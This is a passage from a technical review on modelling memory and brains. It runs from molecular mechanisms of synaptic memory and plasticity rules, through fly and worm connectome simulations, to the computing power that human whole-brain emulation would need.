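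Researchers induced LTP in slices of mouse hippocampus, waited three hours and added ζ-stat, a drug that blocks the bond between KIBRA and PKMζ. The strengthened synapses returned to their original strength over the next few hours, while unstimulated synapses in the same slices did not change significantly. LTP did not return after the drug was washed out. The researchers also trained mice to avoid the part of a rotating arena where they received a shock. Mice injected with ζ-stat a day after training had forgotten the place when tested two days later. Mice without the PKMζ gene remembered it despite the drug, which suggests that ζ-stat erases memory by acting on PKMζ rather than through a side effect.

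That control also raises the old objection that if mice can remember without PKMζ, the brain does not seem to need it. Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *PKMζ-PKCι/λ double-knockout demonstrates atypical PKC is crucial*, tested whether a related kinase, PKCι/λ, takes over. In mice that had lost PKMζ, the amount of PKCι/λ in one layer of the hippocampus rose to about four times normal. When both kinases were removed, LTP lasted only one to two hours, and the mice learned within a session but forgot by the next day. This answers the objection well, but the second gene was deleted three weeks before training, so the experiment can't separate forming a lasting memory from keeping it. The evidence about keeping it comes mainly from the drugs.

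The binding between PKMζ and KIBRA also has to last while individual molecules are replaced. *PKMζ-KIBRA interactions, molecular turnover, and memory* (Hsieh, Cano and colleagues, 2026) argues that single pairs can't last this way, because they fall apart and free PKMζ breaks down quickly. A cluster of three or more pairs could persist, because the remaining members would hold it together while new molecules filled the gaps. AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts protein structures, produced a plausible six-protein cluster in which ζ-stat's target joins one pair to the next. ζ-stat also erased a four-week-old memory in an experiment with five mice per group. This result supports a need for continued binding, but the cluster is still a prediction.

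Older models show that this system, too, can easily be made to act as a switch. *The protein kinase Mζ network as a bistable switch to store neuronal memory* (2010) obtains two stable states from a feedback loop that includes protein synthesis. Models of CaMKII, PKMζ and the loop of Bhalla and Iyengar can all be made bistable, so bistability alone is little help in choosing between them. The amount of each protein matters too. *From Synapses to Circuits, the Role of KIBRA and the WWC Family* (2026) reports that mice have impaired spatial memory when their neurons lack KIBRA or have about 2.5 times the usual amount.

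### Rules that use only spikes or calcium

Network simulations usually leave out all these molecules. The simplest rules depend only on the time Δt from a spike in the sending neuron to a spike in the receiving one:

$$\Delta w=\begin{cases}A_+\,e^{-\Delta t/\tau_+} & \Delta t>0\\[2pt] -A_-\,e^{\Delta t/\tau_-} & \Delta t<0\end{cases}$$

Here w is the strength of the synapse, and the time constants are typically about 20 milliseconds. The synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires first and weakens if it fires second. This rule reproduces the results of experiments with well-separated pairs of spikes, but it fails at high firing rates. Suppose both neurons fire 50 times a second, with the receiving neuron always 10 milliseconds behind. Each of the receiving neuron's spikes then comes 10 milliseconds after one incoming spike and 10 milliseconds before the next. If the strengthening and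 weakening parts of the rule are equally strong, the changes cancel, but in experiments high firing rates favour strengthening.

Michael Graupner and Nicolas Brunel published a rule in 2012 that handles both timing and rate by including calcium. *Plastic Arbor* (2026), which describes a simulator for plasticity in detailed neurons, implements it in a form equivalent to

$$\tau\frac{d\rho}{dt}=-\rho(1-\rho)(\rho_*-\rho)+\gamma_p(1-\rho)\,\Theta[c-\theta_p]-\gamma_d\,\rho\,\Theta[c-\theta_d]+\text{noise}.$$

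The variable ρ runs from about 0 for a weak synapse to 1 for a strong one, and c is the calcium concentration in the spine. The step function Θ is 1 when its argument is positive and 0 otherwise. Calcium above the lower threshold θ_d weakens the synapse at rate γ_d, and calcium above the higher threshold θ_p also strengthens it at rate γ_p. The noise acts only while calcium is above a threshold. After calcium falls below both thresholds, the first term makes ρ drift slowly to 0 if it is below ρ* and to 1 if it is above.

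With τ = 150 seconds, γ_p = 320, γ_d = 200 and ρ* = 0.5, high calcium pushes ρ towards 320/520 = 0.62 with a time constant of 150/520 = 0.29 seconds. Without noise, a weak synapse passes 0.5 after calcium has been above both thresholds for a total of 0.48 seconds. If each pair of spikes keeps it there for 10 milliseconds, that takes about 48 pairs. Afterwards, ρ drifts towards 1 much more slowly, taking about 17 minutes to reach 0.9 from 0.62 and about 40 minutes from 0.51. Calcium between the thresholds pushes ρ towards 0, with a time constant of 0.75 seconds.

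At high rates, calcium from successive spikes adds up and stays above θ_p, so the synapse strengthens. *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning During the Operant Conditioning of Neural Firing Rates* (2014) notes that the rule can also reproduce several forms of dependence on spike timing, the effects of bursts and of groups of three or four spikes, and the influence of a synapse's position on the dendrite. *A generalized mathematical framework for the calcium control hypothesis describes weight-dependent synaptic plasticity* (2025) points out that an earlier calcium rule let every synapse decay towards zero at low calcium. The two stable states in Graupner and Brunel's rule prevent this, but they are built into the equation, so the rule cannot explain what maintains them.

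*A calcium-based plasticity model for predicting long-term potentiation and depression* applies the rule to a detailed model of the neocortex, where every synapse has its own position and calcium signal, and finds that no fixed pair of thresholds works for all of them. *Assemblies, synapse clustering, and network topology interact with plasticity to explain structure-function relationships of the cortical connectome* (2025) simulates millions of such synapses at the low calcium level found outside cells in a living brain, which reduces plasticity. Only a small share of synapses changed, and firing rates stayed stable without an added mechanism to control them. Changes also depended on whether synapses sat close together on a dendrite, an effect that a rule based only on spike times can't capture.

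### What these rules leave out

Some learning depends on events that are seconds apart. In *Dendritic, delayed, stochastic CaMKII activation in behavioural time scale plasticity*, Jain, Nakahata and colleagues (2024) released glutamate at one spine five times, once a second, then waited 750 milliseconds before making the neuron fire. The spine's response grew by 90%, while neighbouring spines barely changed. When they reversed the order, the response grew by 81%. The spike-timing rule, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, predicts almost no change, because a 750-millisecond gap shrinks the predicted change by a factor of about 10¹⁶. Graupner and Brunel's rule also has difficulty explaining these results if calcium from each event disappears within a fraction of a second.

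CaMKII was not detectably active during this stimulation. It became active at an unpredictable moment, usually 10 to 100 seconds later, and across a stretch of dendrite rather than only in the stimulated spine. Blocking it 15 to 30 seconds after the stimulation prevented the strengthening. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) also found a severe deficit in mice without a working T286 site (*A critical role for CaMKII in behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity*). A model of this process must record which spine received the glutamate, because the later CaMKII signal is not confined to that spine. Nobody has identified the molecule that stores this information in the cell.

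Graupner and Brunel's rule also leaves out protein synthesis, so a synapse that reaches the strong state stays there whether or not the cell can make protein. In real neurons, LTP that lasts many hours requires new proteins, and a synapse can use them only if its own stimulation has "tagged" it. Proteins made in response to strong activity at one synapse can therefore preserve a change at another. *Molecular Constraints on Synaptic Tagging and Maintenance of Long-Term Potentiation* (Smolen, Baxter and Byrne, 2012) reproduces this with a compact model in which tagged synapses capture the protein PKMζ.

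Dopamine, which signals reward among other things, changes how spike timing affects a synapse. *Coexistence of Reward and Unsupervised Learning* suggests that the calcium rule could represent this by letting dopamine alter a single parameter. This would add little computation, but a modeller would first have to measure dopamine's effect, since the rule does not include the reactions that produce that effect.

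*Memory Maintenance in Synapses with Calcium-Based Plasticity in the Presence of Background Activity* (2014) examines how ordinary background firing erodes stored changes in simulated synapses, even without new learning. In its calcium-based rule, a memory's lifetime depends on the firing rate, whereas Miller and colleagues' switch loses its state mainly because its molecules are replaced. Fitting both models to the same hour of recordings would not make their predictions for the next year match.

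### Keeping some of the molecules

A modeller who needs drugs or protein synthesis in the simulation can keep a few important molecules and drop the steps between them. Bhalla, Blackwell and Jędrzejewska-Szmek (2021), in *HillTau*, do this with one formula for the level each molecule is heading for and another for how fast it gets there:

$$Y_\infty=Y_{in}\frac{L^n}{K_A^n+L^n},\qquad Y(t+\Delta t)=Y_\infty+\big[Y(t)-Y_\infty\big]e^{-\Delta t/\tau}$$

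Y is the amount of product, Y_in is the amount of starting material, and L is the concentration of the molecule that drives the reaction. K_A is the concentration of L that gives half the maximum effect, n sets how steeply the effect changes with L, and τ is the response time. A single HillTau reaction can represent a whole chain of chemical steps. The program can also jump to the next input or measurement if the interval is short compared with τ.

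The largest worked example was a model of how calcium and the growth factor BDNF control protein synthesis at a synapse. Replacing the whole network with one reaction gave an average error of 11%, but some time courses were off by up to 42%. Adding two intermediate proteins brought the average error below 10% on eight tests not used for fitting. The reduction cut the model from 123 molecules, 120 reactions and over 360 parameters to 10 molecules, 4 reactions and 31 parameters.

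HillTau ran about 100 times faster than rate equations for small models and more than 1,000 times faster for large ones, with errors of 3–9%. The published trend implies that a 31-parameter model takes about half a microsecond to simulate one second of activity. Running that model at each of a neuron's 10,000 synapses would take one processor about 5 milliseconds per second of activity, if updates about once a second are enough.

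The errors measure agreement with the detailed model, not with a real synapse. HillTau has no noise or diffusion, so it can't predict when a switch with a few dozen molecules will flip or how a signal spreads to neighbouring spines. It is also limited in predicting drug effects, because a single reaction may have replaced the step that a drug targets. Bhalla and colleagues built a HillTau model of plasticity in which low calcium removes receptors, high calcium adds them, and a CaMKII switch preserves the result. It uses four reactions and a summation, compared with 215 reactions in Hayer and Bhalla's model.

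| Model | What it can reproduce | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Spike-timing rule | order and spacing of separate spike pairs | firing rate, calcium, seconds-long gaps |
| Graupner–Brunel rule | spike timing, rate, bursts, position on the dendrite | protein synthesis, seconds-long gaps, the cause of its two states |
| Smolen and colleagues | tagging and capture of new proteins, lasting LTP | most of the chemistry behind the tag |
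| HillTau | effects of low and high calcium, control of protein synthesis | noise, diffusion, drug targets inside merged steps |

### Detailed models and measured rates

Some recent models keep more of the chemistry so that a single model can explain many experiments. *A unified computational model for cortical post-synaptic plasticity* (Tuomo Mäki-Marttunen and colleagues, 2020) includes the CaMKII, PKA and PKC pathways and calculates the synapse's strength from the types of AMPA receptor subunit in its membrane. It reproduces spike-timing plasticity that depends on neuromodulators (signalling chemicals such as dopamine) and can be fitted to data from several cortical areas. Fits can weight the pathways differently, so a good fit in one area doesn't establish the rates in another.

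In *A stochastic model of hippocampal synaptic plasticity with geometrical readout of enzyme dynamics* (2023), Yuri Rodrigues and colleagues simulated voltage, calcium, CaMKII and calcineurin with realistic noise, then assigned each combination of enzyme activities to strengthening, weakening or no change. One set of parameters reproduced nine published slice experiments with different spike timings, firing rates and animal ages, which is a harder test than fitting each experiment separately. But the model replaces all the chemistry between the enzymes and the receptors with boundaries between the three outcomes, so it covers the start of plasticity but not its maintenance.

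Few of the rates in these models were measured in spines. *HillTau* cites an estimate of 1,400 kinds of protein in the postsynaptic density, the dense layer of proteins beneath the receptors. Chang and colleagues directly measured one important rate, how quickly calmodulin leaves CaMKII in a spine. But their model's constants for calmodulin's binding to calcium and CaMKII were based on biochemical experiments outside the cell. They also doubled the published maximum rate of phosphorylation at T286, from 6.3 to 12.6 per second, because that fitted their recordings better.

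Even the directly measured rate depends strongly on conditions. Calmodulin took about 3 seconds to leave CaMKII at room temperature but 0.4 ± 0.5 seconds near body temperature. The experiments also used magnesium-free solutions, which remove the normal block on NMDA receptors.

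## The worm and the fruit fly: brain models with most of the chemistry left out

Models of whole nervous systems leave out nearly all the chemistry inside neurons and start from the connectome, the map of which neurons connect to which through synapses. The two best-mapped adult animals are the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, with 302 neurons, and the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*, with about 140,000 in its brain. Biologists make these maps by cutting the tissue into thin slices, imaging the slices with an electron microscope and tracing each neuron from slice to slice. The images show how many synapses join two neurons but very little about the ion channels, receptors and signalling molecules at those synapses. A model built from the map alone therefore tests how well a nervous system can be simulated without these molecular details.

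### Predicting feeding and grooming from the fly's wiring

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons of the fly brain as identical integrate-and-fire units. Software had predicted each neuron's transmitter from the images, which determined whether the neuron excites or inhibits its targets. When neuron j fires, the input to neuron i changes by

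$$\Delta g_i=\pm\,n_{ij}\times0.275\ \text{mV},$$

where n_ij is the number of synapses from j to i. The input fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds, the voltage follows it with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and the neuron fires at 7 mV above rest. With these values, the voltage peaks at 0.157 times the jump in input, so about 162 excitatory synapses have to act at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

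The 0.275 mV is the only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues set it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9, a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. Simulating one second of brain activity takes about five minutes on a single processor thread.

To test the model, Shiu and colleagues used light to activate 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding area, one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but four of them also caused extension. The model was therefore right for 95% of the types, but always predicting no movement would have been right for 87%. More impressively, the model found 10 of the 14 effective types with one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions they tested,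 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this screen.

Some of the model's correct predictions were surprising. Earlier work had suggested that Ir94e taste neurons attract flies to low salt, but in the model they suppressed feeding, except when the sugar signal was strong. Experiments confirmed both effects. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons make 103 and 78 synapses onto the same cell, yet in the model only the first group drove it strongly. Recordings from flies showed the same difference, which synapse counts alone would not have predicted. The basic feeding response also depended on the connection strengths. Sugar activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths, but in only 1 of 100 runs with the strengths shuffled.

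Several of the errors involved missing chemistry or background activity. The model has no spontaneous firing, so inhibiting a neuron has no effect unless something else is exciting it. This probably explains why the model missed Phantom, an inhibitory cell type that triggers feeding in real flies. It also missed the role of another cell type, Usnea. When Shiu and colleagues disabled an enzyme that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides (small protein fragments that carry signals between cells), this impaired feeding, as silencing Usnea does. Usnea may therefore act through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

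The model's results can depend heavily on a single molecular detail, such as whether glutamate excites or inhibits a neuron. In flies it can do either, depending on the receptor, but the model treats it as always inhibitory. Making it excitatory raised the screen's false-positive rate from 1% to 16%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding. The model also treats dopamine and serotonin as ordinary fast excitation.

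Even the strongest sugar stimulus activated only 455 neurons, or 0.4% of the model. The 91% score therefore applies to fairly direct routes from the senses to movement, and is little evidence of how well the model simulates the rest of the brain.

### Giving the fly a body

The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes the system Eon Systems announced in March 2026 as a complete brain emulation connected to a virtual body. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a more limited system. It combines Shiu and colleagues' model with existing models of the fly's visual system and body. Controllers trained to imitate real flies move the legs, while a few output neurons in the brain model set the speed and direction and trigger grooming. Eon chose the strength of these links by hand. The visual neurons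 barely affect behaviour, and hunger, hormones and learning are largely missing.

Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agreed that the company's model was not a full copy of a fly, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. Eon showed that a brain model can select among a few ready-made behaviours in a moving body, but not that the connectome produces the walking.

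A trained controller can make almost any network look capable. Brunton, Tuthill and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, connected the worm's connectome to the fly's body and trained a neural network to turn the activity of worm motor neurons into leg movements. The result walked like a fly. Videos of simulated flies playing computer games have a similar problem. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations with available source code did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, trained a controller that used the fly's connectome as its architecture. It needed less training than controllers with other architectures, so the wiring may be a useful starting point for engineers, but the controller still learned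 its skill through training.

In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) simulated 172,433 neurons of the fly's brain and its nerve cord, which is equivalent to a spinal cord. They did no training and used the parameters that Shiu and colleagues had published. In a simulated body, this network reached 95% of odour sources placed behind walls. A rewired network, in which each neuron kept its number of connections but had different partners, reached 18%, and a random walk reached 7%.

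This tests the wiring much better, but it doesn't test steering, because a hand-written rule compares the odour on the fly's left and right and calculates the turn. The connectome supplies a single number, called the valence, that determines how strongly the fly turns towards the odour. When Minnick and colleagues fixed this number near its normal value, the average number of sources the rewired fly reached, out of three, rose from 0.1 to 2.55. The real wiring's role is to carry the odour signal to the correct output neurons.

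Minnick and colleagues' tests outside the body are more direct. Of 15 pathways with known roles in behaviour, seven passed every criterion. One that failed was the escape pathway, where a large neuron called the giant fibre should activate a jump muscle's motor neuron. In a real fly, gap junctions help connect these two neurons by letting current pass directly between them. The map contains only chemical synapses, and the pathway worked once the researchers added an electrical connection by hand.

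Wiring can also be essential for one part of a behaviour and unimportant for another. *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated the leg circuits of two male flies and compared each with 30 rewired versions. Many of the rewired networks were at least as rhythmic as the real ones. But walking also requires the muscles that extend a joint to alternate with those that bend it, and the real networks produced better alternation than any of the rewired ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect alternation, the real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while their rewired versions scored at most 0.14 and 0.08. Swapping inputs between opposing muscle groups abolished the alternation but left the rhythm intact. A walking rhythm in a connectome model is therefore weak evidence that the model's wiring is right.

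| Model | Taken from the connectome | Trained, fitted or written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Shiu and colleagues | connections in the brain | one overall synaptic strength |
| Eon Systems | the same brain connections | leg control and the links between brain and body |
| Jin and colleagues | the controller's architecture | the controller's behaviour |
| Minnick and colleagues | connections in the brain and nerve cord | rules for turning and stepping |
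| Guan and colleagues | connections in the leg circuits | three overall settings |

A more detailed body model may help. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (Xu [许], 2026) describes a digital fly that researchers from the Janelia Research Campus presented at a conference in November 2026. Its motor neurons connect to each of 96 leg muscles, and its neurons involved in turning were active in patterns similar to those in living flies. The model also uses machine learning, so it needs the same comparison with rewired networks, which outsiders can make once the team releases the model.

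### Stimulating the worm's neurons one at a time

The worm's nervous system is small enough that researchers can test the whole wiring diagram more directly. In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used light to activate one neuron in a worm's head every 30 seconds and measured calcium activity in the others with a fluorescent protein. Combined data from 113 worms covered 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, or 66% of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of these pairs, about 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

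They then simulated the same stimulations with a model based on the connectome. Pairs with larger predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones, but the model predicted the size of the responses poorly. Its R², a common measure of fit, was below 0, which means its predictions were less accurate than giving the average response every time. The fit improved but remained poor when they adjusted the strength and sign of every existing connection to suit the data.

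Part of the discrepancy comes from signals that do not use synapses. Neurons package neuropeptides in dense-core vesicles, which can release them away from a synapse. The peptides then diffuse through the surrounding fluid to any cell with the right receptor. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lack UNC-31, a protein that these vesicles need to release their contents. The connectome model matched the mutants somewhat better than it matched normal worms.

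In 53 pairs, the second neuron responded in normal worms but not in the mutants, so these pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses. They are only 4% of the 1,310 responding pairs, but communication outside synapses is probably more common than that, because the count leaves out pairs that also communicate through synapses. Signals in the 53 pairs were about as fast as in the others. The neuron RID has only a few weak synapses, but activating it produced strong responses in three types of neuron that the connectome model predicted would not respond. All three types have receptors for peptides that RID makes.

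These findings contradict the fly results less than they seem to. Shiu and colleagues mostly asked whether a strong stimulus would activate a particular cell, while Randi and colleagues asked how large the response would be across thousands of pairs of neurons, most of them only indirectly connected. The worm experiment was also limited because the worms were immobilised and the genetic changes that made it possible left them much less active than normal. Some of the misfit may come from the model's assumptions about how neurons respond rather than from missing connections.

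### Maps and models that add the missing signals

*The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* (2023) provides a second wiring diagram, showing possible peptide signals between neurons. It combines data on which neurons make each peptide, which have its receptor, and which peptides bind to which receptors. The network is dense and decentralised, with a large core of highly connected neurons. Several of its hubs are little-studied neurons that seem to specialise in peptide signals. Because a connection means only that a signal is possible, simulating it would also require knowing how much peptide is released, how far it spreads, how long it lasts and what the receptor does to the receiving cell.

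Another way to improve the fit is to use the measured responses. Randi and colleagues built a simulation from these responses, and it predicted which neurons are active together in an unstimulated worm better than the connectome model did. The simulation includes the effects of peptides but does not represent the peptides themselves, so it could not predict the effect of a mutation that removes one. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) simulates a smaller core of neurons that control crawling, and compares their simulated responses to stimulation with Randi and colleagues' data. With no input, the model's forward-crawling neurons settle at higher activity than its reversing ones, so the network favours forward movement. Extending such a model to the whole worm would take better data. The best recordings capture only about half of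 an immobilised worm's neurons at once, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*.

### Slow chemistry that resets a circuit

Peptides, dopamine and serotonin often act as neuromodulators, which change how neurons respond to other signals. A typical neuromodulator binds to a receptor that activates enzymes inside the cell, including the kinases that slowly alter ion channels and synaptic proteins. The effect can last much longer than the original signal. An integrate-and-fire model could represent it as a change in a neuron's threshold or in the strength of a synapse.

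A neuromodulator that slightly lowers a neuron's firing threshold can switch a pathway on. In Shiu and colleagues' model, lowering one neuron's threshold from 7 to 5 mV above rest would reduce the number of simultaneously active synapses needed to make it fire from 162 to 116. An input with 130 synapses would then trigger a spike only when the modulator is present, although the wiring is the same.

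The best-studied example is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a group of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire in a fixed order about once a second. The rhythm usually slows or stops when researchers cut the nerve that delivers neuromodulators, and adding a peptide such as proctolin can restart it. Several peptides open the same kind of channel but act on different sets of neurons, so they produce different versions of the rhythm. Nobody could predict the current rhythm from the ganglion's wiring diagram without knowing which modulators are present. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), brain models still largely leave out neuromodulation.

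### Many settings, one rhythm

The same circuit also gives the best evidence that the exact strengths of channels and synapses may not matter. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters* (2004), Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a three-neuron version of the pyloric circuit with more than 20 million combinations of these strengths. About a fifth of the simulated circuits fired in the right order. Around 450,000, or 2%, also matched the timing measured in lobsters, and some of these had very different channel and synapse strengths from one another. Later measurements showed that the amounts of particular channels in the same identified neuron can also differ two- to fourfold between real crabs.

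This is encouraging for brain simulation, because a modeller might not need to measure every channel. The fly model also tolerates some error. When Shiu and colleagues made all synapses 30% weaker or stronger and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, 85–88% of the predictions were still correct. But 98% of Prinz and colleagues' combinations failed to match the lobsters, so the values can't be chosen independently. Suppose a rhythm requires the product of two conductances to be 9. One animal could have values of 1 and 9 and another 9 and 1, but a model with the average values, 5 and 5, would have a product of 25. Measuring each channel in a different animal and averaging could therefore give a circuit that doesn't work.

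The argument for the opposite reading is that two circuits that match under one set of conditions can differ under another. Warming, for example, speeds up some channels more than others. If a rise of 10 °C doubles the speed of one channel and triples that of another, a rise of 15 °C speeds them up by factors of 2.8 and 5.2. Circuits that depend on these channels to different degrees will then respond differently. In experiments by Lamont Tang, Marder and colleagues, the pyloric rhythm sped up about fourfold between 7 and 23 °C but kept its relative timing. At higher temperatures it broke down in different ways in different animals, revealing differences between them that had not shown at lower temperatures.

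A similar problem affects models of the fly. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) simulated odour learning in the mushroom body, a part of the fly brain that stores odour memories. Whether one part of the real wiring outperformed a shuffled version depended on which types of neuron were active, which the connectome does not specify. The real wiring's memory accuracy was 0.09 higher than the shuffled version's when the settings were tuned freely, but 0.09 lower when they were restricted to match recordings from flies. With the mixture of active cells that the recordings suggest, the model with the real wiring did not learn at all. Liu attributes this failure to the model, since real flies can learn. In a compass circuit that tracks the fly's heading, the real wiring outperformed the shuffled version however Liu chose the settings.

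Liu also cites trained models of the fly's visual system that fell into two groups. Both groups performed a motion task almost equally well, but one type of neuron preferred opposite directions of movement in the two groups. A model can therefore perform a task well even when some of its neurons respond incorrectly.

Someone who wants to explain how flies detect sugar can reasonably rely on the first reading. The second is safer for emulating one particular animal, because the animal will get warm, hungry or frightened. The modeller would need to fit the model to recordings made at several temperatures and with different neuromodulators present, but would not have to measure every channel.

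### Learning over hours and days

None of these experiments tested whether a model changes over time as the animal does. Shiu and colleagues ran their simulations for one second with fixed synapses. Randi and colleagues recorded each worm for at most 40 minutes and measured responses over 30 seconds. A hungry fly and a well-fed one respond differently to the same sugar. A modeller can imitate this by changing the strength of the sugar input, but must already know whether the fly is hungry, because the model leaves out the chemistry that produces hunger.

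Minnick and colleagues did add learning, using a rule that weakens certain synapses in the mushroom body when an odour coincides with a punishment signal. All 20 simulated flies reached the odour source before training, and none did afterwards. With the wiring used exactly as mapped, however, punishment without the odour had almost the same effect. About two-thirds of the neurons that should respond to particular odours were active even when there was no odour, so the rule weakened their synapses whether or not the odour was present. Reducing one class of synapse elsewhere in the odour pathway to 15% of its strength fixed this.

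The program also supplied the punishment signal directly rather than having the network's dopamine neurons produce it. The rule does not model the hours after training, when real flies trained in several sessions separated by rests form a memory that lasts for days and requires new proteins. Simulating one day with Shiu and colleagues' model would take 300 days on a single processor thread. More processors would shorten that, but no synapse would change strength during the simulated day.

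## The human brain: how much detail and computing power an emulation would need

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many as a fruit fly's. Nobody has mapped the human connectome or knows how much of the brain's chemistry an emulation would have to include. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) listed eleven possible levels of detail and estimated the computing power most of them would need. Later discussions often start from their list.

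Zanichelli and colleagues say that a simulation only has to reproduce what a system does, while an emulation must also reproduce the causes inside it. They illustrate the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event the diary doesn't mention, the model would probably make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either recall the event or report having no memory of it.

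### Levels of detail and scale separation

The three coarsest levels describe the brain as functional modules, connected regions or populations of neurons. The finest, level 11, adds quantum effects, though Sandberg and Bostrom find no evidence that these matter for thinking beyond their role in ordinary chemistry. The table gives their estimates for real-time emulation at the levels in between. Each row includes the detail of the rows above it.

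| Level | Added detail | FLOPS | Memory (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking network | the firing of each neuron, simple synapses | 10¹⁸ | 8 × 10¹⁵ |
| 5. Electrophysiology | ion channels, currents and voltages in compartments | 10²² | 10¹⁶ |
| 6. Metabolites | concentrations of metabolites and transmitters | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |
| 7. Proteins | protein concentrations and gene expression | 10²⁶ | 10¹⁹ |
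| 8. Protein complexes | the states of joined proteins | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ |
| 9. Location of complexes | where the complexes are inside the cell | 10³⁰ | 10²¹ |
| 10. Single molecules | the position and random behaviour of each molecule | 10⁴³ | 3 × 10²⁶ |

An emulation at one of these levels can work only if the brain has scale separation there. A laser has scale separation because physicists can predict how its beam grows and decays without following individual atoms, but a turbulent fluid doesn't, since its small eddies change the large ones. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the brain has at least one such cut-off somewhere between atoms and the whole organ. It might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule could replace the chemistry, or between single molecules and concentrations. They conclude that whole brain emulation is infeasible if there is no cut-off.

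Small events can affect behaviour. Stimulating one neuron can influence an animal's decision, and one open channel can trigger a spike in a thin axon. Scale separation may still be possible, because Sandberg and Bostrom don't require an emulation to repeat the exact history of the original brain, which no model could do for long if the brain is chaotic. The emulation has to behave as the original might have with the same kind of noise, so a modeller can replace individual channel openings with random numbers that have the right statistics.

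Details that change the statistics, such as the distance between calcium channels and vesicles, are harder to leave out. If the channels move, a release probability fitted to their old positions is no longer accurate. Whether the brain has scale separation may therefore depend on the purpose of the emulation.

### The largest machines and simulations

The supercomputer El Capitan runs at 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOPS, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. Colossus, xAI's AI cluster of 100,000 graphics processors, could in theory exceed 10²⁰, but only with less precise 16-bit numbers. xAI planned to double it, and even a cluster ten times as fast would reach only 10²¹. The largest machines exceed the 2008 estimate for a spiking network, but they fall short of the estimate for electrophysiology by a factor of 10 to 100 and the estimate for metabolites by a factor of at least 10,000.

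Memory is a tighter limit than speed. El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, less than the 8 petabytes listed in the table for a spiking network. It is about 42,400 times as fast as the Earth Simulator was in 2004 but has 540 times as much memory. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore see memory and the links between chips as the main hardware limits on simulating a mammal's brain.

The largest simulations described here use integrate-and-fire neurons. One, by Lu and colleagues, had 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses. It ran on 14,012 graphics processors, 65 to 119 times slower than real time, depending on how often the neurons fired. Another simulated 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum on Japan's K computer and ran 578 times slower than real time.

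These projects show that computers can handle the number of neurons, but they are poor evidence that integrate-and-fire neurons are enough. Lu and colleagues used about a twentieth of the 10¹⁵ synapses that Sandberg and Bostrom assume, and generated the connections from statistics based on brain scans. They then fitted the model to fMRI, which tracks blood flow averaged over hundreds of thousands of neurons, so a model could match the data even if the wrong cells were firing.

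Sandberg and Bostrom also predicted when each level would become affordable, but those dates are now mainly of historical interest. Extrapolating from supercomputers, they expected $1 million to buy 10¹⁸ FLOPS by 2019. If El Capitan cost $600 million, which Zanichelli and colleagues give as a typical price for a leading supercomputer, $1 million buys about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOPS.

### How the estimates change with their assumptions

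Each estimate multiplies the number of things to update by the operations per update and the updates per second. For metabolites, Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10¹⁶ compartments with 100 substances in each:

$$10^{16}\times100\times10^{3}\ \text{operations}\times10^{4}\ \text{s}^{-1}=10^{25}\ \text{FLOPS}$$

The weakest assumption is that every substance needs 10,000 updates a second. Simulating spikes requires updates that frequent, but Sandberg and Bostrom note that most metabolites change over seconds or longer. One update a second would cut the estimate to 10²¹ FLOPS. The solver would then need a way to handle the fast reactions between metabolites, such as treating them as already settled.

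Calcium and transmitters change within milliseconds and would still need frequent updates. If five of the 100 substances kept the full rate, they would need 5 × 10²³ FLOPS. That assumes 1,000 operations per update, which is a lot for one concentration. With 20 operations, the five would need 10²² FLOPS and would account for most of the computation.

The estimate for electrophysiology depends even more on the number of compartments. Sandberg and Bostrom assume 10,000 per neuron, or about one per synapse. They count about 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond but multiply by 10,000 steps a second instead of 1,000, so their total is ten times too high. It should be 10²¹ FLOPS. Zanichelli and colleagues use five compartments per neuron in the more complex of their two scenarios. If each compartment takes 1,200 operations per millisecond, as in the Hodgkin–Huxley model, 10¹¹ such neurons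 need only 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOPS, excluding synapses.

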